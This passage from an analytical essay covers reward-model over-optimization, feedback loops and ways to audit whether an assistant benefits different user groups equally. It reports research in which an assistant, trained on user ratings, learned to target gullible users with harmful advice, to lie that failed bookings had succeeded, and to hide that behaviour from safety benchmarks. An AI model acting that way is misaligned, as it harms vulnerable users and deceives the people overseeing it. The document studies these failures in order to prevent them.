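Later work found much the same pattern with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also describes training without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for length did not remove the problem. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of selection methods that includes best-of-n. The normal example shows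 that this can't be true for every kind of error, but the claim fits what researchers usually observe. More capable judges may not solve the problem either. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models that reason before scoring. These beat simpler ones on validation tests, but their advantage shrank and often reversed when developers optimized against them.

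All these experiments leave out part of the gap between score and benefit. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up captures the difference between a reward model and its labels, but not any difference between the labels and what people really want. The gold model's judgement was correct by definition. In the hospital case, the equivalent would be measuring errors in predicting cost but not the difference between cost and illness.

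### Training on the approval of people who can be misled

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied an assistant that learns from its users' ratings. The researchers started with a small Llama model that Meta had trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. After each round, the researchers trained the assistant towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones.

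The conversations covered personal problems, bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics. At first, harmful responses could win over all the simulated users, and within a few rounds the assistant learned to give such responses. It endorsed choices that would hurt the user, and when a booking failed, it sometimes claimed success, because the user couldn't see the error.

Few real people would reward bad advice about their personal problems, so the researchers next made only a small share of users "gameable", meaning that harmful responses could win their approval. A short background text implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the assistant, and that the others made up their own minds. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to identify them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving the other 98% suitable advice. The result also held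 when the text did not describe the gameable users as gullible, so the assistant could use other cues.

This differs from best-of-n with a reward model that makes larger errors for one group. Here, a single policy learned two ways of behaving because each earned good ratings from the people who received it. An audit of ratings would therefore have found little to correct, even though one group was being harmed. An overall measure of benefit could also miss this harm. If 98 users each gain 1 unit and 2 users each lose 5, the average is still a gain of 0.88.

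Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem either, because the model that had learned to target the 2% scored the same as the original. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the personal conversations. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and began discouraging users from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

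It is uncertain how far these results apply to real users. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harm, so the experiment can't show how many such people exist. A language model wrote the background texts, which are probably clearer than the hints real users give. The researchers call their risky-advice set-up unrealistic because the simulated users had a good experience after making the harmful choice. They chose not to test real people because repeated deployment would have been expensive and possibly unethical. In support, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human judges about factual and coding questions.

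Regardless of those details, the experiment shows that if a small group rewards harmful answers and the assistant can recognize its members, the assistant can learn to exploit that pattern through ordinary training, without anyone intending it. Results were similar with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. A product with millions of users would also supply many more examples of a 2% minority than the simulation did.

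### Users who leave

A slower process works through the data. Users who get poor service may stop using an assistant, and they then stop supplying feedback. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled this for systems that developers retrain on their users' data. If $N_g(t)$ is the number of users in group $g$ at time $t$, then

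$$N_g(t+1)=\nu_g\,N_g(t)+b_g$$

where $\nu_g$ is the share who stay and $b_g$ is the number of new arrivals. With constant values, the group settles at $b_g/(1-\nu_g)$ users.

Suppose 100 people from each group join every month, and 90% of group A's users stay each month but only 70% of group B's. Group A levels off at 1,000 users and group B at 333, so group B falls from half the users to a quarter. The next version of the system gives group B's needs less weight, and the group's retention may fall further. The overall monthly retention rate still rises from 80% to 85%, because the users most likely to leave are now a smaller share of the total. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) makes the same point about accuracy, which can improve overall while getting worse for a shrinking minority.

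The loop can begin even when a system treats both groups equally. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, one group wants a setting of −1, the other wants +1, and the developer uses the average of what current users want. With equal numbers the setting is 0, which suits both groups equally badly. If one group happens to gain a few users, the setting moves towards what that group wants, more of its members stay, and the setting moves further. Under the example's retention rule, the imbalance grows by about 10% per round at first, and the system ends up serving one group.

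The researchers also tested an autocomplete system, with about 1,000 responses from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each worker typed tweets in either African American English or Standard American English, then said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers proposed *distributionally robust optimization*, a training method that ignores examples the model already handles well and gives extra weight to the ones it handles worst, without needing to know which group anyone belongs to. Among workers typing African American English tweets, it raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%, with slightly worse results for those typing Standard American English.

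Those answers came from real people, but the researchers simulated the months of arrivals and departures that followed. The workers also typed tweets the researchers assigned, so they did not necessarily speak the dialect. The remedy poses a risk for reward models because it gives more weight to all examples that a model handles badly, including mistaken and malicious ratings as well as those from a neglected minority.

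For assistants, the loop probably runs more slowly than in this model, because developers also pay workers for judgements, and those workers don't leave when the product disappoints them. The loop may also run in the wrong direction, because people leave when they are dissatisfied, which is different from being harmed. In the study of sycophancy described earlier, people who talked to the flattering model were more eager to come back. If that holds over months, people harmed by flattery will stay and keep rating it highly, while those who dislike it will disappear from the data.

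### Whether restraint can keep the gap small

Optimization need not produce large gaps. With independent normal errors, it helps both groups, and the gap grows slowly. Going from 16 to 64 responses quadruples the compute needed to generate them, widens the gap by 0.11, and raises group B's benefit by 0.41. That is a good result for anyone who wants to raise benefit without requiring equality. The serious cases are those in which one group's benefit falls, and developers have several ways to guard against them.

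Better reward models are one. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models over-optimized less, and that more comparisons also helped, once there were more than about 2,000. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimated how much a given amount of data can support. A 70-billion-parameter gold model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and much smaller reward models learned from them. Their theory puts a ceiling on the improvement over the starting model:

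$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

$M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the divergence the developer allows, $\sigma$ is the spread in response quality, and $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to a prompt. In the experiments, the best gold score for each amount of data closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, though $\log M$ fitted about as well for some reward models.

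The formula is fairly encouraging for groups with little data. Suppose that group A has 300,000 comparisons, group B has 3,000, and the reward model learns about each group only from that group's comparisons. Group B's ceiling is then just 19% lower than group A's if $p=1$, and 31% lower if $p=0.01$. But group B's data also supports less divergence (8.7 units against 13.3 when $p=1$), so a divergence budget that suits group A could over-optimize for group B. The formula also assumes that judges' choices reflect the true reward apart from random noise, so it doesn't cover consistent errors.

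A stronger drift penalty limits the damage from such errors. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes a flawed reward as a mixture:

$$r=w\,q+(1-w)\,s$$

where $q$ is the probability that a response is acceptable, $s$ is a feature that judges reward although it has no bearing on acceptability, and $w$ is the weight on the part that matters. Suppose an honest answer is acceptable to 80% of users and contains no flattery ($q=0.8$, $s=0$), and a flattering answer is acceptable to 30% ($q=0.3$, $s=1$). The weight $w$ is 0.8 in group A and 0.5 in group B, so the reward model prefers the honest answer for group A and the flattering one for group B. Before training, the two answers are equally likely, and 55% of users get an acceptable response.

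| Drift penalty $\beta$ | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55.2% | 54.7% | 0.6 points |
| 1 | 57.5% | 51.9% | 5.6 points |
| 0.1 | 74.0% | 33.8% | 40.2 points |

The heaviest penalty nearly eliminates the gap, but it protects group B by preventing most of the training's effect, so group A gives up nearly all of the 19 points it could have gained. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty similarly had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve responses for a given amount of drift, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. There is also little theoretical reassurance about moderate drift. Choi and colleagues' bound on how much the gap can widen no longer rules anything out once divergence reaches 0.5 units, and choosing the best of 4 responses already involves about 0.64.

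Another difficulty with early stopping is that someone has to decide when to stop. Suppose the curve is $R(d)=d(a-bd)$, with $a=1$ for both groups, $b=0.2$ for group A and $b=0.4$ for group B. Group A makes up 90% of users.

| Where the developer stops | $d$ | Benefit, A | Benefit, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At group B's peak | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| At the peak of the average | 2.27 | 1.24 | 0.21 |
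| At group A's peak | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0 |

A developer who watches the average will stop when group B has already lost two thirds of what it could have gained. A developer who uses maximin would stop at group B's peak, and group A would miss out on a quarter of its benefit. With best-of-n, the developer could avoid this conflict by generating fewer responses for group B, if the system could identify which group each prompt came from. Earlier, cutting group B's responses to equalize scores made the group worse off, but here the same cut would help. The developer can only find out which situation applies by measuring benefit.

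Collecting new judgements during training can also help, because the reward model then learns from the kinds of responses the assistant has started to produce. Wang and colleagues report that this slows over-optimization, but that each round helps less than the last. It works only if the new judges can recognize the problem. For advice that looks good until someone follows it, new ratings would contain the same mistake unless they included hindsight feedback, which people give after seeing how the advice turned out.

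The evidence is mixed on how much optimization needs to be restrained in practice. Bias grew during training in Demir and colleagues' experiment but shrank in Eloundou and colleagues' study of ChatGPT, and neither team tracked what happened to users.

No published study appears to have measured over-optimization separately for different groups of real users. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues used gold models in place of people and did not divide their results by group. Williams and colleagues compared two groups, but simulated both. Hashimoto and colleagues asked real people about autocomplete, then simulated the consequences. OpenAI's sycophantic update reached real users, but not as an experiment, and OpenAI's account of it does not compare groups. The mechanisms that would widen a gap are well understood, and some appear reliably in simulations, but how much they widen it in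 a deployed assistant is unknown.

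## Whether benefit can be measured and trained on

The main objection to judging an assistant by benefit is that benefit is hard to measure. Results arrive weeks or months after the conversation, as in the British and Kenyan trials, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Following up with people also costs money and can mean asking about their debts, illnesses and marriages. Their replies are still only another proxy for benefit. The profit a shopkeeper reports may be wrong, and such errors may be larger in one group than in another.

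*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes that developers follow users over time, ask them to reflect on earlier conversations, and collect data on their behaviour using privacy-preserving methods. This could ease the privacy problem, but developers would still learn the outcomes late and would still need a comparison group to measure benefit.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a developer gives the assistant to a random half of $N$ people and later measures how everyone is doing. If the outcome has standard deviation $\sigma$, the estimated average effect has a standard error of $2\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. Researchers usually want 80% power, which is an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. As *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) explains, the true effect must then be 2.8 times the standard error. For an effect of 0.2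 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 58th, this gives

$$2.8\times\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}=0.2\,\sigma\quad\Rightarrow\quad N=784$$

A test of equal benefit has to detect something harder, which is a difference between two groups' gains. If the smaller group makes up a share $p$ of the sample, the variance of this difference is $4\sigma^2/\big(N\,p(1-p)\big)$, according to Reichmann, LaValley and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor*. For a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the number of people needed becomes

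$$N=\frac{784}{p(1-p)}$$

| What the trial has to detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| Average effect of 0.2 | about 800 |
| Difference of 0.2 between groups of equal size | about 3,100 |
| Difference of 0.2, with one group a tenth of the sample | about 8,700 |
| Difference of 0.1 between groups of equal size | about 12,500 |

The bottom row is 16 times the top one. Comparing two differences instead of one accounts for a factor of 4, and looking for an effect half as large accounts for the other 4.

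A trial with only enough people to detect an average effect can miss real differences between groups and exaggerate the ones it finds. With 784 people, the chance of detecting a difference in effect of 0.2 between two groups of equal size is 29%, so a result of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the groups benefit equally. For a difference of 0.1, the chance is 10%, and the estimates that reach significance are on average more than three times the true difference. Medical researchers have the same problem. In an example from *Challenges and Solutions to Pre- and Post-Randomization Subgroup Analyses*, a trial needs 240 patients to detect a cancer drug's overall effect but 898 to detect that it works only on high-grade tumours.

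A developer can run a smaller trial by recruiting equally from each group. If one group is a tenth of all users, the total falls from 8,700 people to 3,100, although the trial then needs about 1,570 from the smaller group instead of 870. Fixing each group's numbers in advance also protects against a wrong guess about a group's size. If a developer plans for a group to be 20% of the sample and it turns out to be 10%, power falls from 80% to 56%. Reichmann and colleagues warn that fixed quotas can delay a trial, because researchers have to turn people away once a group is full.

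Measuring people beforehand also reduces the number of people a trial needs. If the earlier measurement has a correlation of 0.7 with the later one, adjusting for it removes about half the variance and so halves the number of people needed. If half the variation in people's reports is random error, the trial needs twice as many people as it would without that error.

These numbers are large for an academic team but manageable for a big AI company. Liang and colleagues paid their participants about $13 an hour. At that rate, two hours of each person's time would cost about $84,000 for 3,100 people and $235,000 for 8,700, not including staff or the work of checking outcomes. So the objection based on cost is strongest when the auditor is an outsider or when there are dozens of groups to compare.

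Training on benefit is harder than measuring it. A trial produces a few averages about one version of an assistant, whereas InstructGPT's reward model learned from comparisons of responses to 33,000 prompts. Waiting months for the outcome of each response would be impractical.

### Rating an answer after a simulated outcome

Liang and colleagues avoid the wait by simulating what happens next. Their method, hindsight simulation, produces training data for a shopping chatbot in five steps:

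1. A language model plays a shopper with a fixed requirement, such as 8K resolution, and talks to the chatbots of two shops.
2. In each shop, the simulated shopper buys one of three products or leaves with nothing.
3. A simulator reveals how the purchase turned out, such as whether the television really has 8K resolution.
4. The shopper, who now has both the conversations and the outcomes, says which shop gave better service.
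5. The developer trains the chatbot on 10,000 of these comparisons, with or without a separate reward model.

Ordinary training leaves out step 3. A reward model trained on these comparisons works as before, and only the label has changed, as in the hospital case.

To see why this helps, let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the true state of the world, and $U(s,z)$ the expected gain of a user who acts on $z$ when the world is $s$. The two kinds of evaluation are

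$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P_W}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

Here $b$ represents the user's beliefs about the world, and $P_W$ represents the simulator's assumptions about it. A persuasive chatbot can change $b$, but it can't change $P_W$ as long as the developer keeps the conversation out of the simulator's input.

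Suppose a chatbot falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, and the shopper is 95% sure the claim is true. A suitable set at the best price scores 1 and an unsuitable one scores −1, so the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The hindsight value is −1. If the chatbot answers honestly and the shopper buys nothing, both values are 0. The lie therefore scores higher than the honest answer in foresight but lower in hindsight.

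In simulation, a small Llama 2 chatbot had an average utility of −0.71 after ordinary training and 0.18 after hindsight training. But satisfaction fell from 0.97 to 0.41 on a scale from −1 to 1, so a developer who looked only at ratings would have picked the worse chatbot. The method did not depend on an especially good simulator, since utility was still 0.12 when the small chatbot's own, less accurate model simulated the outcomes.

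Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a Llama 3 chatbot on 200 people. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product.

| | Ordinary training | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
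| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, yet people who used the ordinary chatbot did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. This is good evidence that training can raise benefit without direct measurements of real outcomes. But the setting favored the method, because the shop had a table of facts that determined whether a purchase was right, participants spent none of their own money, and the exercise took about five minutes. It would be much harder to predict with a simulator whether someone should leave a job.

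Liang and colleagues don't report results by group, and all the participants were in the United States. The study was also too small to reliably detect a difference in gains between two equal-sized groups unless that difference was at least about 0.59, which is as large as the average gain.

Ratings given in hindsight can miss bad advice even when the simulator predicts the outcome correctly. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a shopper wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot mentioned only a suitable model at $950, although another suitable one cost $770. The shopper bought it, found that it had adjustable racks, and had no reason to complain. Real people looking back on advice also know how it turned out, but not what a better answer would have done for them.

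### When the simulator knows some groups less well

A simulator has to predict what people will do with an answer and what will happen to them, and it may do both better for some groups than for others. In the earlier example of shop owners, group A gained $10 from an answer that suggested price cuts and a new product. Group B made a different choice from the same suggestions and lost $2. If a simulator modeled everyone's choices on group A's, it would predict a $10 gain for both groups. An evaluator using that prediction would prefer this answer to one that recommended no change, even though group B would do better with no change.

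Some such errors are harmless. The same simulator would correctly rank the answer without the price cuts above the answer with them for both groups, even though it would estimate group B's improvement at $2 instead of $6. Hindsight simulation also only has to do better than a judge guessing at outcomes without help.

Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's mistakes give the chatbot no incentive to deceive, because the mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot writes. That seems right about persuasion, but training can still favour any course of action that the simulator overrates. If all lenders in the simulator are patient, the chatbot will learn to tell group B to wait, even if its language is honest.

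They did check their simulated shopper against people, in ten scenarios with 30 participants each. The simulation picked the same shop as the majority every time, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small test, since a simulation that picked the majority's shop 75% of the time would still match all ten majorities about once in 18 attempts. More importantly, matching the majority doesn't show that the simulation is right about minorities. If 20 of the 30 people in every scenario came from group A and 10 from group B, the simulation could match every majority while being wrong about everyone in group B.

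A developer could check a simulator on each group with a fairly small sample. About 140 real people from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting that the simulator predicts 95% of one group's choices and 85% of another's. The developer could then try to improve the simulated users for groups it predicts badly. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) describes one method. A language model writes a description of a user from a real conversation, several other models play the user from that description, and a judge lists how the models' behaviour differs from the real person's. The first model then revises the description. However, this tests how users talk, and a simulation can get that right without predicting what they do afterwards. Liang and colleagues leave personalized simulation to future work, noting that users differ in expertise and tolerance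 for risk, so the same outcome can be worth different amounts to them.

### Testing and correcting the label

A developer with too little outcome data to train on can still use it to check the ratings. One test is whether a score predicts its intended outcome better than it predicts a rival outcome. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) presents such a test for outcomes with two possible values. The auditor uses part of the data to convert the score into a probability of the intended outcome and, separately, a probability of the rival one. The auditor then uses the remaining data to calculate how far each probability was from what happened for each person. The score passes if its errors on the rival outcome are significantly larger. If there are several intended outcomes, the auditor ranks the errors for each person instead.

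Coston applied the test to a model that predicts law students' first-year grades. The model passed for gender but failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students. A version trained to hide race also failed.

The result for race is less clear than it looks. Because 93% of the students were white, even a random score would seem to predict race better than grades. The conversion step would give everyone a 93% chance of being white, for an average log loss of 0.25. For grades, where half the students were above the median, the loss would be 0.69. Other figures in the paper still support Coston's worry about the original model. Given one white and one non-white student, it scored the white student higher 89% of the time, but it ranked students with higher and lower grades correctly only 63% of the time. The test is weaker evidence about the version that was supposed to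 hide race.

With a reward model, an auditor could avoid this problem by testing pairs of responses in random order. The intended outcome would be whether the first response left users better off, and the rival outcome might be whether it was more flattering than the second. Because the order is random, each outcome is true about half the time. Using the difference between the two scores cancels their arbitrary level. The auditor would run the test in each group. Coston stresses that passing is necessary but not sufficient, and that failing is inconclusive because the sample may be too small. This matters for minorities because their samples are usually too small.

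A measurement model corrects the label using an explicit assumption about how it goes wrong. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* does this for diabetes. Earlier research estimated that 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes have no diagnosis, compared with 16% of insured ones. If 10% of each group had a diagnosis, the true rates would be about 14.1% for uninsured people and 11.9% for insured people. The full model assumes that the disease has to be more severe before an uninsured person gets a diagnosis, and sets the thresholds to match the 29% and 16% estimates. Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated everyone's risk. The corrected model came close to one trained on blood tests, although the share of people it classified correctly rose only from 85.8% to 86.2%.

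Something similar could work for ratings. Let $a_g$ be the share of answers that group $g$ approves of, and $m_g$ the share of unhelpful answers that its members approve of by mistake. If they approve of every helpful answer, the share that really helps is

$$h_g=\frac{a_g-m_g}{1-m_g}$$

Suppose two groups of users each approve 80% of the answers they receive, including all the helpful ones. If group A approves 20% of its unhelpful answers and group B approves 50%, then 75% of group A's answers are helpful, compared with 60% of group B's.

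A developer can't work out $m_g$ from the ratings alone, because many combinations of $m_g$ and $h_g$ produce the same approval rate. The developer needs outside evidence, such as a follow-up of a few hundred people. Wrong assumptions can bring the bias back. In the paper's simulation of crime and arrests, predictions became systematically wrong for some neighbourhoods when the researchers assumed the wrong relationship between crime and policing. The paper also warns that using a protected trait such as race in the correction may be illegal.

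If $m_g$ is uncertain, the developer can still use sensitivity analysis to calculate how much the uncertainty matters. As $m_g$ for group B rises from 40% to 60%, the share of answers that help falls from 67% to 50%. Group B does worse than group A throughout that range, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) applies sensitivity analysis to standard measures of fairness. An auditor describes how the recorded data might differ from the truth, chooses a number for the size of the difference, such as the share of wrong labels, and has a computer search for the best and worst values of the fairness measure that fit the data. The auditor then increases that number until the results stop being informative.

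For a model of people's incomes, Fawkes and colleagues allowed up to 5% of labels to be wrong and 5% of the population to be missing from the data. In the worst case, the violation of equalized odds reached its maximum possible value, though the analysis doesn't estimate how likely that case is. They warn that unrealistic assumptions can narrow the range of possible violations and give a false sense of security, so they advise auditors to begin with as few assumptions as possible.

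If a reward model agrees with judges on 75% of pairs in each group, and up to 5% of each group's ratings are wrong about which response is more beneficial, the model prefers the more beneficial response in 70% to 80% of each group's pairs. That rate could differ between groups by up to 10 percentage points, even though agreement with judges is equal. If up to 20% of the ratings were wrong, the difference could be as large as 40 points.

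Across 14 datasets, Fawkes and colleagues found that demographic parity, in its original sense of equal rates of decisions, was the measure least affected by such errors. This offers only limited support for equal mean scores, because demographic parity is robust due to making little use of outcomes, and for the same reason it cannot show whether anybody benefited.

### An audit that uses both scores and benefit

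Scores are easy enough to check for every group, and an auditor can then use outcomes to interpret them. Suppose an assistant helps people claim grants and refunds. Group A makes up 90% of its users and group B the other 10%. The auditor first measures agreement rates on thousands of pairs from each group and finds 74% for group A and 73% for group B.

The auditor then recruits 4,704 people, half from each group, for a three-month trial. A third get no assistant. Another third get the assistant and see one of 16 responses to each question, chosen at random. The rest see the highest-scoring of the 16. The trial can therefore measure both the benefit of having the assistant and the benefit of a higher score. In both groups, the highest-scoring response scores 2 points more on average than the random one, and adding a constant to every score wouldn't change this difference. The outcome is the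 money each person receives, which has a standard deviation of $500. All the results are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Money received with no assistant | $400 | $300 |
| Money received with random responses | $520 | $400 |
| Money received with highest-scoring responses | $640 | $390 |
| Benefit of random responses | $120 | $100 |
| Benefit of highest-scoring responses | $240 | $90 |
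| Benefit of each extra point of score | $60 | −$5 |

The 95% margin of error is about $50 for each benefit and $25 for the value of a point. An extra point is therefore worth between $35 and $85 to people in group A, and between −$30 and $20 to people in group B. With random responses, the difference in benefit between the groups is well within the margin of error. A larger difference appears when the developer selects responses by score, which helps group A a great deal but has no detectable benefit for group B.

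A developer who wanted only equal agreement would see nothing to fix. A developer who wanted only equal benefit could show everyone random responses, which would cut the gap from $150 to $20. But group A would lose $120 per person and group B would gain perhaps $10, so this would be close to levelling down. It makes more sense to leave group A's responses alone and find out what is wrong with group B's.

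The developer might find from the conversations that the highest-scoring responses list every possible grant, and that people in group B start several claims and finish none. The developer could then collect ratings from members of group B after they have tried to claim, check that simulated users from group B also abandon their forms, and retrain the reward model on hindsight feedback. A second trial, with 784 people from group B, would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of $100.

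At two hours per person and the rate that Liang and colleagues paid, the two trials would cost about $148,000 in payments to participants. They would take at least six months, and 1,568 people would go without the assistant during the first trial. Measuring agreement rates would cost far less, so the auditor checks them for every group and runs trials for only a few. An unequal agreement rate is one reason to choose a group for a trial, but it can't be the only one, as group B shows. Other reasons include complaints, abandoned tasks and what is known about a group's circumstances.

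The audit could still go wrong in several ways. People whose claims failed may not answer the final survey. If a fifth of the group B members with the highest-scoring responses dropped out after receiving nothing, and nobody else dropped out, the true average would be $312 instead of $390 and the benefit $12 instead of $90. The choice of groups also matters, since a split by gender would have missed the gap among Kenyan business owners. Testing more traits makes false alarms more likely. If no real differences exist, nine independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 37% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Money is also a proxy for benefit, since the same sum is worth more to some people than to others.

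The value of a point also holds only for the kinds of responses that the trial included. Training can push an assistant well beyond the best of 16 responses, where a point may correspond to a different amount of benefit. The developer would then have to pay for another trial to measure benefit again after each major round of training.
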